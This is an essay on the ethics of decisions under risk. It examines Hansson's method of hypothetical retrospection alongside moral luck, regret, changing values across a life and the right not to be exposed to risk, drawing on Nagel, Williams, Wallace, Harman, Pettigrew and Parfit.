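In *Moral Luck* (1979), a reply to Williams with the same title, the philosopher Thomas Nagel uses "moral luck" for cases where something significant about a person's action depends on factors beyond his control, but we still judge him for it. He distinguishes four kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck* calls resultant, circumstantial, constitutive and causal.

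Resultant luck, which is luck in how our actions turn out, is the kind of moral luck most relevant to Hansson's method. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations we face. For example, a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament, such as being envious or cold, and causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what we do.

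Nagel describes a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and is killed because of the bad brakes, but only for slight negligence if no child appears. Yet he was equally negligent in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road. Similarly, a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement may face a manslaughter charge if somebody is walking there, and a much less serious charge if nobody is.

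Nagel suggests that blame in such cases corresponds to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This cannot be literally true, because a negligent driver who harmed nobody would then deserve no blame, and Nagel thinks he deserves a little. But it captures the idea that bad luck magnifies an existing fault, so a driver who was not at fault deserves no blame however bad the outcome.

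Some decisions under uncertainty are more like the painter's. The Decembrists persuaded their troops to revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825. Nagel writes that they would be heroes if they had won, but they lost, and they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers who had followed them. He denies that in every such case there must be some decision that would "make reproach unsuitable no matter how things turn out". Hansson's method is a search for such a decision, though he accepts that the search sometimes fails.

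### The argument against judging by prior knowledge

These examples suggest an argument against Hansson:

1. Some choices, such as the painter's, are justified only if they succeed.
2. The chooser cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed.
3. So no test that he applies beforehand can settle whether his choice is justified.
4. Hypothetical retrospection judges a choice only by what the chooser was justified in believing beforehand.
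5. So hypothetical retrospection cannot settle whether such a choice is justified, and leaves something out.

The painter doesn't know how talented he is, but Williams's joke about professors exaggerates his ignorance. A year of full-time painting near home or the opinions of a few good artists would give him some evidence. If he left without looking for any, his choice would be harder to defend, however good his pictures turned out to be.

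*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* argues that intrinsic luck does not exist. If a project fails because of something internal to it, the failure is not simply bad luck, so a painter without talent was not unlucky. Williams's answer is that the painter's talent is a matter of luck relative to his deliberations, because he did not know when he left whether he had any. This is the relevant kind of luck for hypothetical retrospection, which judges people by what they knew.

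The argument that the painter's ignorance makes all advance tests fail is weaker. Nagel points out that we can often say beforehand how a verdict will depend on the result. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned but has only been careless if it has not. Nagel argues that if our judgement of the painter is moral, it must work the same way, so the painter could say before leaving that success would justify him and failure would make his act unforgivable.

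Hansson's rule could use such conditional verdicts if we dropped the information constraint, but this would not help the painter. The rule requires an alternative to be acceptable in every branch, so he would imagine the branch in which he fails, find his departure unforgivable there, and reject it. As long as staying at home was acceptable, he would have to stay. In general, the rule could not approve a choice that only success can justify unless success were certain.

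The argument also depends on what "justified" means. Williams is mostly concerned with rational justification, especially what the painter can coherently think about his own decision. He grants that even a successful painter may be unable to justify himself to the people he left. Hansson asks whether a choice that affects others is morally permissible. The painter's success might therefore justify his decision in his own eyes and still leave his children with a legitimate complaint.

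An example in Williams's essay supports Hansson here. A trustee may not gamble with children's money, even if all the profits would go to them and he would be entitled to take the same risk with his own. Winning the gamble does not begin to remove the objection. Likewise, good luck does not excuse the factory owner who had no fire alarm.

Williams did not want to treat the painter as simply outside morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* presents his conclusion as a dilemma: either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the supreme kind of value. Nagel replies that the painter's case shows only that a person's deepest feelings about his life need not be moral ones. Williams ends by allowing that the painter's justification, if he gets one, may not be a moral one. If so, the argument shows that we may care about things other than permissibility when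 we look back on a choice, but not that Hansson's method gives the wrong answer about permissibility.

### Whether results alter blame

Some philosophers think that even Nagel's two drivers are equally to blame. In *The case against moral luck*, Enoch and Marmor (2007) start from the apparent moral difference between reckless driving and reckless driving that kills someone, and argue against moral luck. We can explain the apparent difference without supposing that luck affects blame. When a driver has killed a child, we suspect that he was driving worse than other people do, and we are often right. But Nagel stipulates that his two drivers are equally negligent, so in their case our suspicion is wrong.

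Good intentions can also hide faults that have nothing to do with luck. *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* describes well-meaning relatives who look after an elderly invalid but exaggerate his mental decline and so disregard his wishes. An outsider could have told them that they were misjudging him, so bad luck does not explain the harm they do.

Nagel agrees that it seems irrational to blame people for results they could not control. But he argues that the same reasoning applies to their temperaments, the situations they faced and the causes of their decisions. If we disregard all of these, we have nothing left to blame anyone for, and Nagel offers no solution.

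A woman deciding whether to have her brakes checked does not need to know whether outcomes affect blame. Skipping the check is hardest to defend in the branch where a child runs into the road, whether the child's death would make her more blameworthy or only make her negligence impossible to ignore. Either way, she should have the brakes checked. The question matters more to a judge sentencing a driver who skipped the check.

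### What a faultless driver owes

In Williams's own example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his. Williams thinks the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, and calls this feeling agent-regret. People will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him that it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too readily.

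The driver may also want to make amends. Williams proposes a test for cases in which someone has to compensate a victim. If the person's unease would disappear once he learned that an insurance company had paid, he regards the harm as merely a cost that is fair for him to bear. Insurance cannot make up for some losses, such as the death of a child, and the driver may feel that he should still do something.

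Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether such a feeling makes sense for a driver who was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams thought it would be insane to demand that a rational person never feel it. R. Jay Wallace doubts that causing the harm matters most. In *Replies*, he gives more weight to "personal regret", which people feel when something damages what they are attached to, as the child's parents do. This explains the parents' grief well, but it is less clear how it explains the driver's, since he had never met the child.

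However this dispute turns out, what the driver feels and owes after the accident is a separate matter from whether he was right to drive. He can defend having driven carefully, even in this branch, but it would be strange to begin his visit to the parents with that defence. A factory owner who bought the alarm may have nothing to apologise for after a fire and still owe his injured workers help.

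Hansson's method can take account of such duties because the chooser considers the whole course of events. An owner who imagines visiting burned workers in hospital may realise that he could not afford to support them. He can then add an alternative, such as both buying the alarm and insuring the workers. If the insurance is cheap, he may find it hard to defend buying only the alarm.

### Regret and justification in Wallace's account

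Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) also separates whether a choice was justified from how the person later feels about it. Wallace's *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) defines all-in regret as a preference that things should have been otherwise, and affirmation as the opposite preference. His main example, from Derek Parfit, is a teenager who decides to have a child although she is far too young to look after it properly. She comes to love the child, who would not have existed if she had waited, so she cannot wish, all things considered, that she had waited, even though her decision remains unjustified.

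Wallace objects to the same step in Williams's argument, since the painter's inability to regret his decision does not justify it. In his review of the book in the London Review of Books, Nagel reports a simpler example. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. You cannot regret that he let you down, but he still should have kept his promise.

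Wallace adds that affirming a person or project we love commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for their existence. For example, a man's ancestors may have met in a refugee camp during a senseless war. His wife, who cannot wish that he had never been born, would then have to affirm the war. Nagel calls this extravagant and suggests that affirmation extends only a limited way into the past. But if Wallace is right, the example counts against Williams, because nobody would conclude that the war was justified.

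Wallace may have misread Williams. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016), he answers Carla Bagnoli, who thinks that the painter's own projects gave him sufficient reason to leave, and that this is why he need not regret it later. Wallace objects that success would then play no part in justifying him. If Bagnoli is right, Williams is also less of a problem for Hansson, because the painter could state his reasons before he left, though they might still not be good enough to give to his family.

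Wallace thinks the successful painter should both affirm and regret what he did, because his family still has claims on him. A review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Wallace's definitions make these attitudes incompatible, so it is unclear what the painter is supposed to feel. This is a serious problem for Wallace's account of regret, but Hansson needs only the claim that being unable to regret a choice does not justify it.

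Jones explains in *Regret and Affirmation* that Wallace thinks we should be concerned with justification when we deliberate, and with regret or affirmation when we look back. Hansson has people deliberate by imagining that they are looking back. This need not confuse the two concerns, as long as people ask only whether the choice was justified and not whether they will be glad of it. The teenager can foresee that she will love her child, but if that justified her choice, it would do so in almost every branch.

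The philosopher Bernhard Salow agrees that the outcome cannot make a wrong choice right, but thinks that it can sometimes make remorse and blame inappropriate. Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, distinguishes two ways of looking back. A person may use everything he now knows, or only the information he had when he chose, combined with the values he has acquired since. Salow's painter regards painting as a mere hobby when he leaves and discovers its importance to him later. Salow compares him with two others:

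| Case | Using all he knows now | Using only what he knew then, but his later values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, and succeeds as a painter | Glad he did it | Approves |
| Stakes the family's savings on roulette, and wins | Glad he did it | Disapproves |
| Leaves and proves talented, but falls ill and cannot paint | Wishes he had stayed | Approves |

Salow thinks that only the last column bears on remorse. In his roulette example, winning does not make it any less reckless for the player to have risked his family's savings. Hansson would agree, but he would also reject the later values that allow the other two men to approve of leaving. He and Salow can still reach the same verdict on the choice itself, because Salow holds that whether an act was wrong depends on the values that should have guided the person when he acted.

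### What the method can say about the painter

If the painter tries hypothetical retrospection before he leaves, he will probably find leaving hardest to defend in the branch where he paints badly for thirty years and his children grow up without him. He can tell them that he had a chance of becoming a great artist and could not have known that he would fail. If he honestly thinks that this chance was a good enough reason, his choice is defensible even though he failed, and Williams is wrong that he would have nothing to say for himself. If he thinks it was not enough, the choice is also wrong in the branch where he succeeds, because his children can make the same complaint there and he cannot answer it by pointing to his pictures.

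So under this method, the verdict on the painter's choice cannot depend on whether he later paints the pictures. Success can still make a great difference in other ways, for example by giving him a life he can affirm. People who love his pictures may be glad that he went to Tahiti and still think he ought to have stayed at home.

Using the method, he would also have to consider alternatives that Williams's story leaves out. He could go for one year and send money home, or wait until his children are older. If either would give him a fair chance to develop his talent, leaving for good becomes harder to defend. Williams could reply that some artists have to break with their old lives completely. If so, the painter has only two alternatives, and staying is hardest to defend if he grows old and bitter at home without finding out whether he had talent. Even then, most people would think he was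 allowed to stay. Whether he was also allowed to leave depends on what he owes his family, which he has to judge by his own moral views.

He also cannot use the method to find out whether he will be glad he went, because that depends partly on his talent and partly on what he will care about after years of living as a painter.

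## Whose values judge the choice afterwards

After thirty years in Tahiti, Williams's painter may care much more about art than he did when he left, and much less about his family. If he judged his departure by those later values, he might approve of it no matter how badly he painted. Hansson's method prevents this with the present-values constraint, which requires the decision-maker to judge her choice, from every viewpoint, by the moral values she holds while deliberating.

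Hansson argues that only a person's present moral values bind her when she chooses, so she has no reason to apply values that she expects to acquire but does not endorse. The later self she imagines therefore knows which branch came about but judges the choice by her present values. Hansson concedes that it may be philosophically awkward to ask what she would think in ten years if her values never changed, but he sees no practical difficulty, because people find it hard to imagine reasoning from moral values other than their own.

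The argument works well against corruption. Suppose a new manager sees that her older colleagues no longer mind misleading customers, and expects to become like them. Her future indifference does not make it acceptable to mislead a customer today. But people also expect to learn. A nurse about to start work in a prison may suspect that she is too quick to condemn prisoners and that a year there will correct her. She can act on this suspicion without breaking the constraint, because she already thinks that better-informed moral judgements deserve more trust.

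Hansson requires a decision-maker's beliefs to be justified, but not his values. A factory owner who never opened the inspector's letter about the wiring cannot plead ignorance, since he must judge himself by what he was justified in believing. But an owner who has never asked himself whether his workers' safety matters as much as his own may judge himself by whatever lax standard he has. People agree fairly well on what a careful person would have found out about the wiring but much less on which values she would have, so requiring justified values too would bring in the moral theory that Hansson meant to leave open.

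### Preferences that will change

Hansson makes an exception for preferences. He thinks it is often reasonable to consider expected changes in them, but he admits that the line between moral values and personal preferences is not always clear.

Some cases are easy. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he should obviously consider what he will enjoy then.

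Thomas Nagel imagined someone with a brief desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and thought it would be irrational to act on that desire alone. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends the rival view that only a person's current desires give her reasons, and argues that this view can still make sense of prudence. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* takes a middle position, on which future reasons sometimes have authority now.

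A persimmon is no use to someone who no longer wants it, but a promise to give a month's wages to famine relief next year still has a point even if the donor expects to have become stingy by then, because she wants the money to reach hungry people whether or not she will still care about them. So one way to draw Hansson's distinction is to ask whether the thing is worth having only if the person still wants it when it comes.

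A case in the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) falls between the two. She imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now doesn't mind what others call her laziness and wimpiness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. Hansson's exception lets her count her future satisfaction as a reason to join if the changes are matters of preference, but not if they are moral matters.

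A woman deciding whether to enlist may expect army life to make her enjoy being strong and feel content to obey orders. She can count the strength as a benefit, because being strong is mostly good for someone who likes it. But if she now thinks that people ought to question orders, she cannot count her later contentment with obeying as a benefit, because it is part of what she objects to. If she is unsure whether her dislike of authority is a principle or just her temperament, she can imagine looking back twice, once on each assumption, and see whether she could defend enlisting both times.

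### Choices that produce their own approval

Hansson cites Williams's complaint that Rawls ignored changes of preference. Such changes matter because the choice partly shapes the person who later looks back on it. The painter would learn to value a painter's life in Tahiti by living it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values, as having a child often does. In 2019, she and Cass Sunstein pointed out that such experiences are a problem for a common test of nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forcing them. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers judge it legitimate. But as Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudging, they may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Hypothetical retrospection would have the same defect without the present-values constraint. A mining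 company could train its workers to be proud of working in danger and then cite their pride as proof that the danger was acceptable.

Harman examines the argument that people should make a choice because they will later be glad they did. She once used it when deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, concluding that she should work because she would be glad to have done so. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way for conceiving now, since she would be as glad of her child as Parfit's teenage mother. Harman considers the girl's reasoning bad, even though her prediction is correct and her later gladness will be reasonable.

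The inference would be sound if a person should always prefer now what she reasonably believes she will reasonably prefer later, provided she will then be in no worse position to know or evaluate things. Harman argues that this principle is false because what it is reasonable to prefer depends on whom one loves. The mother can reasonably prefer life with her actual child to a better-organised life with a different child. The girl does not yet love that child, so she does not have the same reason for that preference.

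In Harman's other main case, parents choose whether to cure their deaf baby with an implant. If they refuse, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character deafness has shaped, and will not wish they had chosen otherwise. She concludes that this does not justify refusing. She also believes that deafness is worse than hearing, which many deaf people dispute, but her objection to the inference does not depend on that belief.

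In her view, later gladness about a choice is evidence that it was the better one, because people are usually glad of better choices. She lists several things that cancel this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when it comes from a drug that makes people happy with terrible decisions. It may rest on misleading information or come from love for a particular person. The chooser may also be unable to identify with the person they would have become otherwise.

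How glad someone would be afterwards is no guide to which option to choose either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the fifth, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased with her prudence, because prudence arouses weaker feelings than love does.

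Hansson's footnote on preferences needs limits like these. The girl's later love is an expected change in her preferences, so his exception seems to let her cite it in favour of conceiving now, although he says only that it is "often" reasonable to consider such changes. With Harman's conditions added, she can cite that she will be happier with the hours of a night job once she is used to them, but not that she will love a child she now has good reason not to conceive.

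Paul raises a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that people cannot know what becoming a parent will be like for them until they have done it. The constraint spares the chooser from predicting her future moral values, but she still has to estimate future preferences that she cannot picture. In Pettigrew's theory, a full description of a possible future includes what the person will then value, which fits Hansson's method well. Someone considering parenthood can treat loving it and finding it a burden as different branches, estimate from her friends' experience how likely each is, and ask whether she could defend the choice in both. She can do this without knowing how either would feel.

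### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Derek Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who is due to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes a version in which he says "corrupted later self", so he condemns the older man's values in advance by his own.

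Parfit's example depends on his view that a person survives through connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares this to the survival of a nation. Historians sometimes find it more accurate to divide Russian history into the Empire and the Soviet Union than to speak of one continuous Russia, and the wife may find it more accurate to divide her husband's life the same way. She may then think she has obligations to two people, and that the middle-aged cynic cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man she married.

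Parfit distinguishes the husband from a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, whatever he says later. He argues that addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, so the friend can ignore his pleas without supposing that he has become somebody else, whereas the husband is thinking clearly when he is older.

Under Hansson's constraint, the young man can defend signing the document because he judges the choice by his socialist values, even when he imagines regretting it at fifty. When the older man asks his wife to revoke it, he is making a new decision and must judge it by the values he holds then. Neither man has authority over the other under this method. The wife must make her own decision, based on her own view of how much such a promise counts.

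The example also shows a drawback of the constraint. The young man's gift remains stable if there are accidents, bad harvests or ungrateful peasants, but not if his own values change, because at fifty he will think it was foolish. Hansson can offer decision stability only to people whose moral values stay the same. That limit seems acceptable, since the young man could avoid that later judgment only by keeping the land to please a cynic he would despise.

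The young man should still consider his cynical older self's complaint about losing the estate. If Parfit is right that a later self is somewhat like another person, he has to consider it much as a factory owner has to consider a worker's complaint. He can answer that the peasants had a better claim to the land. If he had given it to a theatre company he happened to adore at twenty, he would have no such answer, and the older man's wishes should have counted for more.

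Simon Beck argues in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that the example is more complicated than Parfit thought and that his view might be much harder to live by than he allows. A wife who owed loyalty mainly to the man she married would have reason to wonder, after every serious change in his opinions, which of her promises still held.

### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew thinks a person should make such choices by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, not by her present values alone. He compares a person over time with a group. Someone who decides on behalf of a group may rely on her own well-informed beliefs, because everyone in the group wants true beliefs. But the other members could complain if she relied only on her own desires.

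His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work. The police would allow her very little self-direction, so she would find the job frustrating if she did not change. But she expects that police work would make her value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that the conservation job has a utility of 6 for her past, present and future selves. The police job has a utility of 2 for her past and present selves and 18 for the later self who has grown into it. If *w* is the weight of that later self, the police job is worth

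$$2(1-w) + 18w = 2 + 16w$$

which is more than 6 when *w* is more than 1/4.

| Weight of the future police officer | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 1/4 | 6.0 | 6 | Either |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |

If Aneri weights her three selves equally, she should join the police. Adding up their values makes sense only if one can compare how much different selves value things on a single scale. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons are possible, but Pettigrew devotes a chapter to defending them.

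For preferences, averaging is an attractive way to fill out Hansson's exception. Someone who expects to enjoy police work for thirty years should not refuse it just because the idea bores her now. Averaging becomes a problem when the change involves moral values. In one of the futures that Pettigrew lists for Aneri, she has to enforce a law she thinks immoral. Suppose that after ten years as a police officer she enforces it without qualms. If we average her values, her later comfort counts in favour of joining. Under Hansson's constraint, she judges this branch by what she thinks of the law today, and her later comfort makes it harder to defend.

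Pettigrew faces a similar problem with Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to do so now but knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committing is worth 10 to him now and nothing to his retired self, while keeping the money is worth nothing to him now. If his retired self has a weight of 1/5 and his present self 4/5, committing scores 8. Keeping the money scores more than 8 if his retired self values it above 40. So with fixed weights, his retired self's preference would prevail just by being strong enough, which Pettigrew finds wrong.

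Pettigrew therefore makes the weight of a future self depend on how close its values are to the person's present ones. If the retired Fernando's utility for keeping the money rises to 80, committing is still the better choice as long as his weight has fallen below 1/9. This is the result Pettigrew wants, but he gets it only by letting Fernando's present values determine how much a dissenting later self counts. Hansson's constraint does much of this more directly.

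The adjustment also has a drawback. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would change him. Discounting by distance would give slightly less weight to the self he hopes to become. Under Hansson's constraint, his wish to change can count fully because he has it now.

Pettigrew and Harman disagree about why later gladness misleads. Harman thinks it is normally good evidence, while Pettigrew thinks it depends on the wrong comparison. Pettigrew imagines a diner choosing between two menus in a laboratory canteen. The first comes with lemon sorbet and a pill that makes him love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second comes with chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes him hate both, chocolate slightly less. He should plainly choose the first, although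 he will then wish he were eating chocolate. He has to compare how much he would enjoy each dessert given the tastes he would have when eating it, and what he would think of the other dessert doesn't matter. This is a convincing criticism of regret, but Hansson's method does not use regret of that kind, and the diner could defend choosing the sorbet to anyone.

### Institutions and the people they expose to risk

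In a blog post about his book, Pettigrew calls a person facing such a choice a "corporate entity", a collective of selves with different values. Hansson's constraint is harder to apply to a literal collective, such as a company or a ministry, because he writes of a single deliberator. Board members with incompatible values could each look back separately, and the safest choice would be one that every member could defend. If they found none, they would have to vote, and some would then share responsibility for a choice they consider indefensible.

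The successors of those who made a decision may judge it by different values. In the 1950s, many doctors kept a diagnosis of cancer from their patients because they thought it kinder. A hospital board that approved the practice could have imagined a patient dying uninformed and still found the policy acceptable. Most doctors today would say that it wronged the patient. A board cannot be expected to apply moral views that nobody around it holds, but some patients at the time did want to know. If the board had imagined one of them finding out, it might have recognized the objection then.

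The people exposed to a risk may already hold different values from the board when it decides. Suppose a company wants to build a reservoir that might flood a village's burial ground, which its directors regard as cheap land. Even if the directors don't believe the ground is sacred, they can recognise that the villagers would lose something sacred to them, and they have to weigh that loss as a fact about the branch in which the flood happens. If they left it out, they would conclude that they owe the villagers only the market price. Their own values still settle how much the loss weighs, so directors who care little about other people's religion will give it little weight. They can find out how badly they have misjudged it by asking the villagers, which is more reliable than imagining their answer.

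### When nobody is left to look back

An imagined evaluator with the decision-maker's moral standards takes her place in branches where she is dead or unable to reason. Hansson introduces this evaluator in a footnote, as an exception to his claim that the method uses only situations that could really occur.

The chooser's death alone does not undermine hypothetical retrospection. The later self who judges the choice is already a kind of stand-in, because she has to ignore what she has learned since the choice and any change in her values. An engineer who designs a dam to last two hundred years can imagine someone with her conscience standing in the flooded valley, and the people who live there can still object.

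Dementia is a harder case. Suppose a scholar who prizes his intellect signs an instruction that doctors should not treat him for pneumonia if he develops dementia. Years later he has dementia, and he enjoys his meals and the garden. An evaluator with the scholar's old values may approve of letting him die, but the man still has preferences, even if he cannot defend them. When the scholar signs, he should therefore consider the man he may become as one of the people his decision affects. If he relies only on the evaluator's judgment, he leaves out the person with the most to lose.

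Hypothetical retrospection is hardest to apply to a branch in which everybody has died, through nuclear war or, as some people fear, through advanced AI. An imagined evaluator can still condemn the choice that led there, because the chooser makes that judgement in the present. But imagined hindsight gets much of its seriousness from picturing the people one would have to face, and in this branch nobody is left to suffer, grieve or be angry. The chooser can recover some of that seriousness by choosing an earlier viewpoint, while people are still dying and can ask why she took the risk.

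An earlier viewpoint does not help with people who will never be born. Some people believe that a choice can wrong only those who exist at some time, so human extinction is terrible for the last generation and for nobody else. Others believe that the loss of all later generations would be by far the worst part. The evaluator has the chooser's standards and so inherits whichever belief she started with. A factory owner with a poor sense of what he owes his workers might change his mind when he imagines meeting them after a fire, but people who never exist cannot tell the chooser that she counted them wrongly.

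## Which arguments count: probability, uncertainty and risks to other people

Someone defending a choice from an imagined future may use any argument that her own moral views support. Hansson outlines two kinds that he expects to matter in decisions about risk. The first concerns how likely an outcome was and how well the chooser could have known this, and the second concerns the people she exposed to the risk.

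### Probability as a reason

Some precautions are useful in only one branch, as a flood wall is useful only if the river floods. Hansson counts a high probability of that branch as a valid argument for the precaution and a low probability as a valid argument against it. The chooser does not need exact probabilities to use these arguments, since she may know that a flood is more likely than an earthquake without being able to say how likely either is. Expected utility requires an exact probability for every possible event and uses it as a weight in every decision.

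An example from Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. Someone has to choose between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so if she minimises expected deaths, she must expose the single person. Looking back after his death, she would have to tell his family that she had singled him out for a 90 per cent risk of death so that a hundred others could avoid a 1 per cent risk. If she spread the risk and one of the hundred died, she could say that she had exposed nobody to more than a 1 per cent risk.

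Hansson accepts comparing expected deaths when the aim is to reduce the total. In the seat-belt case, he calls the difference between 300 expected deaths a year with compulsion and 400 without it a strong argument for compulsion, provided that the figures are accurate. The usual objection, that such laws are paternalistic, does not concern the number of deaths.

If the deaths are independent of one another, a yearly total typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value, which is 17 for 300 deaths and 20 for 400. By this rough calculation, the chance that optional belts would lead to fewer deaths in a given year is less than 1 in 10,000. Real totals vary more than this, since an icy winter affects many drivers at once, but the difference in deaths would still be clear within a few years.

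### Rare events

Hansson denies that such arithmetic can justify single decisions about rare events, where outcomes do not average out, but expected values can still be a good guide to these decisions. Suppose an engineer has to choose a valve for a tank that she will fill only once. One valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting and killing the operator, and another at the same price has a 1 in 10,000 chance. She could not defend choosing the more dangerous valve, and comparing the expected number of deaths gives the same answer. Erman and Möller (2018) similarly argue in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* that a theory that measures risk only by expected harm may be inadequate in general but still valuable where the options do not differ in other morally important ways, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily.

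Hansson's seat-belt argument depends at least as much on his assumption that only total deaths matter as on the frequency of accidents. Suppose that drivers who wore belts drove faster, so that the law saved 200 drivers a year but killed 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths would still fall from 400 to 300, as predictably as before, but the minister would also have to answer the families of the dead pedestrians, who had gained no safety in return for the added risk.

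How often a choice comes up matters more when one option risks a likelier but smaller accident than the other. A 1 in 20 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that fifty die both have an expected toll of 0.05. A government that faced ten thousand such choices could expect about 500 deaths if it always took the same option, whichever that was, so it would have little reason to prefer either. A village of fifty people that faces the choice once has a good reason to care which option is taken, because one of them might wipe it out. The villagers may reasonably prefer either the likelier, smaller accident or the option that will almost certainly harm nobody.

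### When uncertainty widens what is permitted

A man wants to buy his wife a ticket to one of two plays for her birthday. If he knows which she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it. If he has only a vague idea of her taste, he may feel free to choose the play he would rather see himself. Hansson takes this as an example of a general tendency for uncertainty to widen the range of acceptable choices. He calls this tendency uncertainty transduction, because uncertainty about the facts carries over into morality.

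The tendency also applies to uncertain probabilities. In Hansson's other example, an expert committee estimates that drug A has a 70 per cent chance of curing a patient and drug B an 80 per cent chance. The drugs are otherwise alike. Hansson thinks that the physician is probably required to prescribe B if the estimates are well founded, but has much more freedom to choose if they are uncertain. He leaves readers to work through the hypothetical retrospection themselves.

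Suppose the estimates come from trials with thousands of similar patients. Prescribing A is hardest to defend if it fails. The patient can then say that the doctor knew B cured eight people in ten and A only seven, and that nothing else favoured A. She may point out that B might have failed too, but this does not explain why she gave him the smaller chance. Prescribing B is also hardest to defend if it fails, but then she can tell him that it was the best chance he had, so only B is acceptable.

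Prescribing A was a mistake whether or not B would have cured him. A fails to cure thirty of every hundred patients. B cures ten more than A overall, so it must cure at least ten of these thirty and might cure all of them. The chance that B would have cured this patient is therefore somewhere between one in three and certainty, depending on how much the groups of patients cured by the two drugs overlap.

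Suppose instead that the committee had tested each drug on only ten patients, and that A cured seven and B eight. Someone who began with no opinion about either drug should think there is about a one in three chance that A is better. The physician has used A for years and finds it easier to prescribe. If it fails, she can tell the patient that the trials showed very little and that she chose the drug she knew. This is a much better defence than she had before. Without her experience of A, she would again have no answer when the patient asked why she had not tried B. Uncertainty weakens the argument for B, so a lesser reason can prevail, but she still needs such a reason to choose A. The husband's wish to see a particular play is a lesser reason of this kind.

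An expected-utility theorist would allow her less freedom. If she started with no opinion and then took these small trials into account, she should estimate the patient's chance of a cure at about 75 per cent with B and 67 per cent with A. If the disease is fatal, eight percentage points are a lot to give up for her convenience, and she should prescribe A only if her experience with it raises his chances. For a mild rash, her convenience might be enough reason to prescribe A. Hansson's principle is most persuasive where little is at stake, as with the theatre tickets.

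Uncertainty also helps to justify randomized clinical trials. According to an influential account that Hansson mentions, assigning treatments at random is permissible because nobody knows which treatment is better for the patient. A physician may enter her patient in a trial of A against B after the first ten results, but not after results from thousands of patients have shown that B is better.

Hansson acknowledges that uncertainty can have the opposite effect. In his example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a builder may throw a brick down from a high building if he knows that nobody is below, but if he is unsure, he must look first. A chooser who doesn't know which of two acts is better for someone tends to be free to do either, but not knowing whether an act will hurt somebody can take away a freedom she would otherwise have.

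### The right not to be exposed to risk

In ordinary life, people may not harm someone against her will just because somebody else would gain more than she lost. Hansson extends this to risk, arguing that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless strong reasons override it) not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm to her health or property. Risk-benefit analysis leaves out this right because it adds up everybody's risks and benefits regardless of who bears the risks and who gets the benefits, so it treats a man who risks his own life to make a fortune the same as one who risks his neighbour's.

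The right not to be exposed to risk by others must have many exceptions, or nobody could drive a car or light a stove near other people. Hansson calls the question of when to allow exceptions the exemption problem. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that a few people could then block industries that everybody needs.

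Another answer is to set a limit on the probability of harm. Most people think driving is unacceptable if the chance of running over a pedestrian is 1 in 10, and acceptable if it is 1 in a billion. But *Risk Ethics* finds no credible way to derive a limit between these, and calls it implausible to set one without considering the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that small risks accumulate. If the limit for each hazard were 1 in 1,000, a factory could have 200 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing somebody, and stay within the limit despite an almost 10 per cent chance of a death. Setting the limit for each person instead also has a strange result, because an owner could expose 10,000 people to a risk just below 1 in 1,000, and kill about ten of them, but could not expose one person to a risk just above it.

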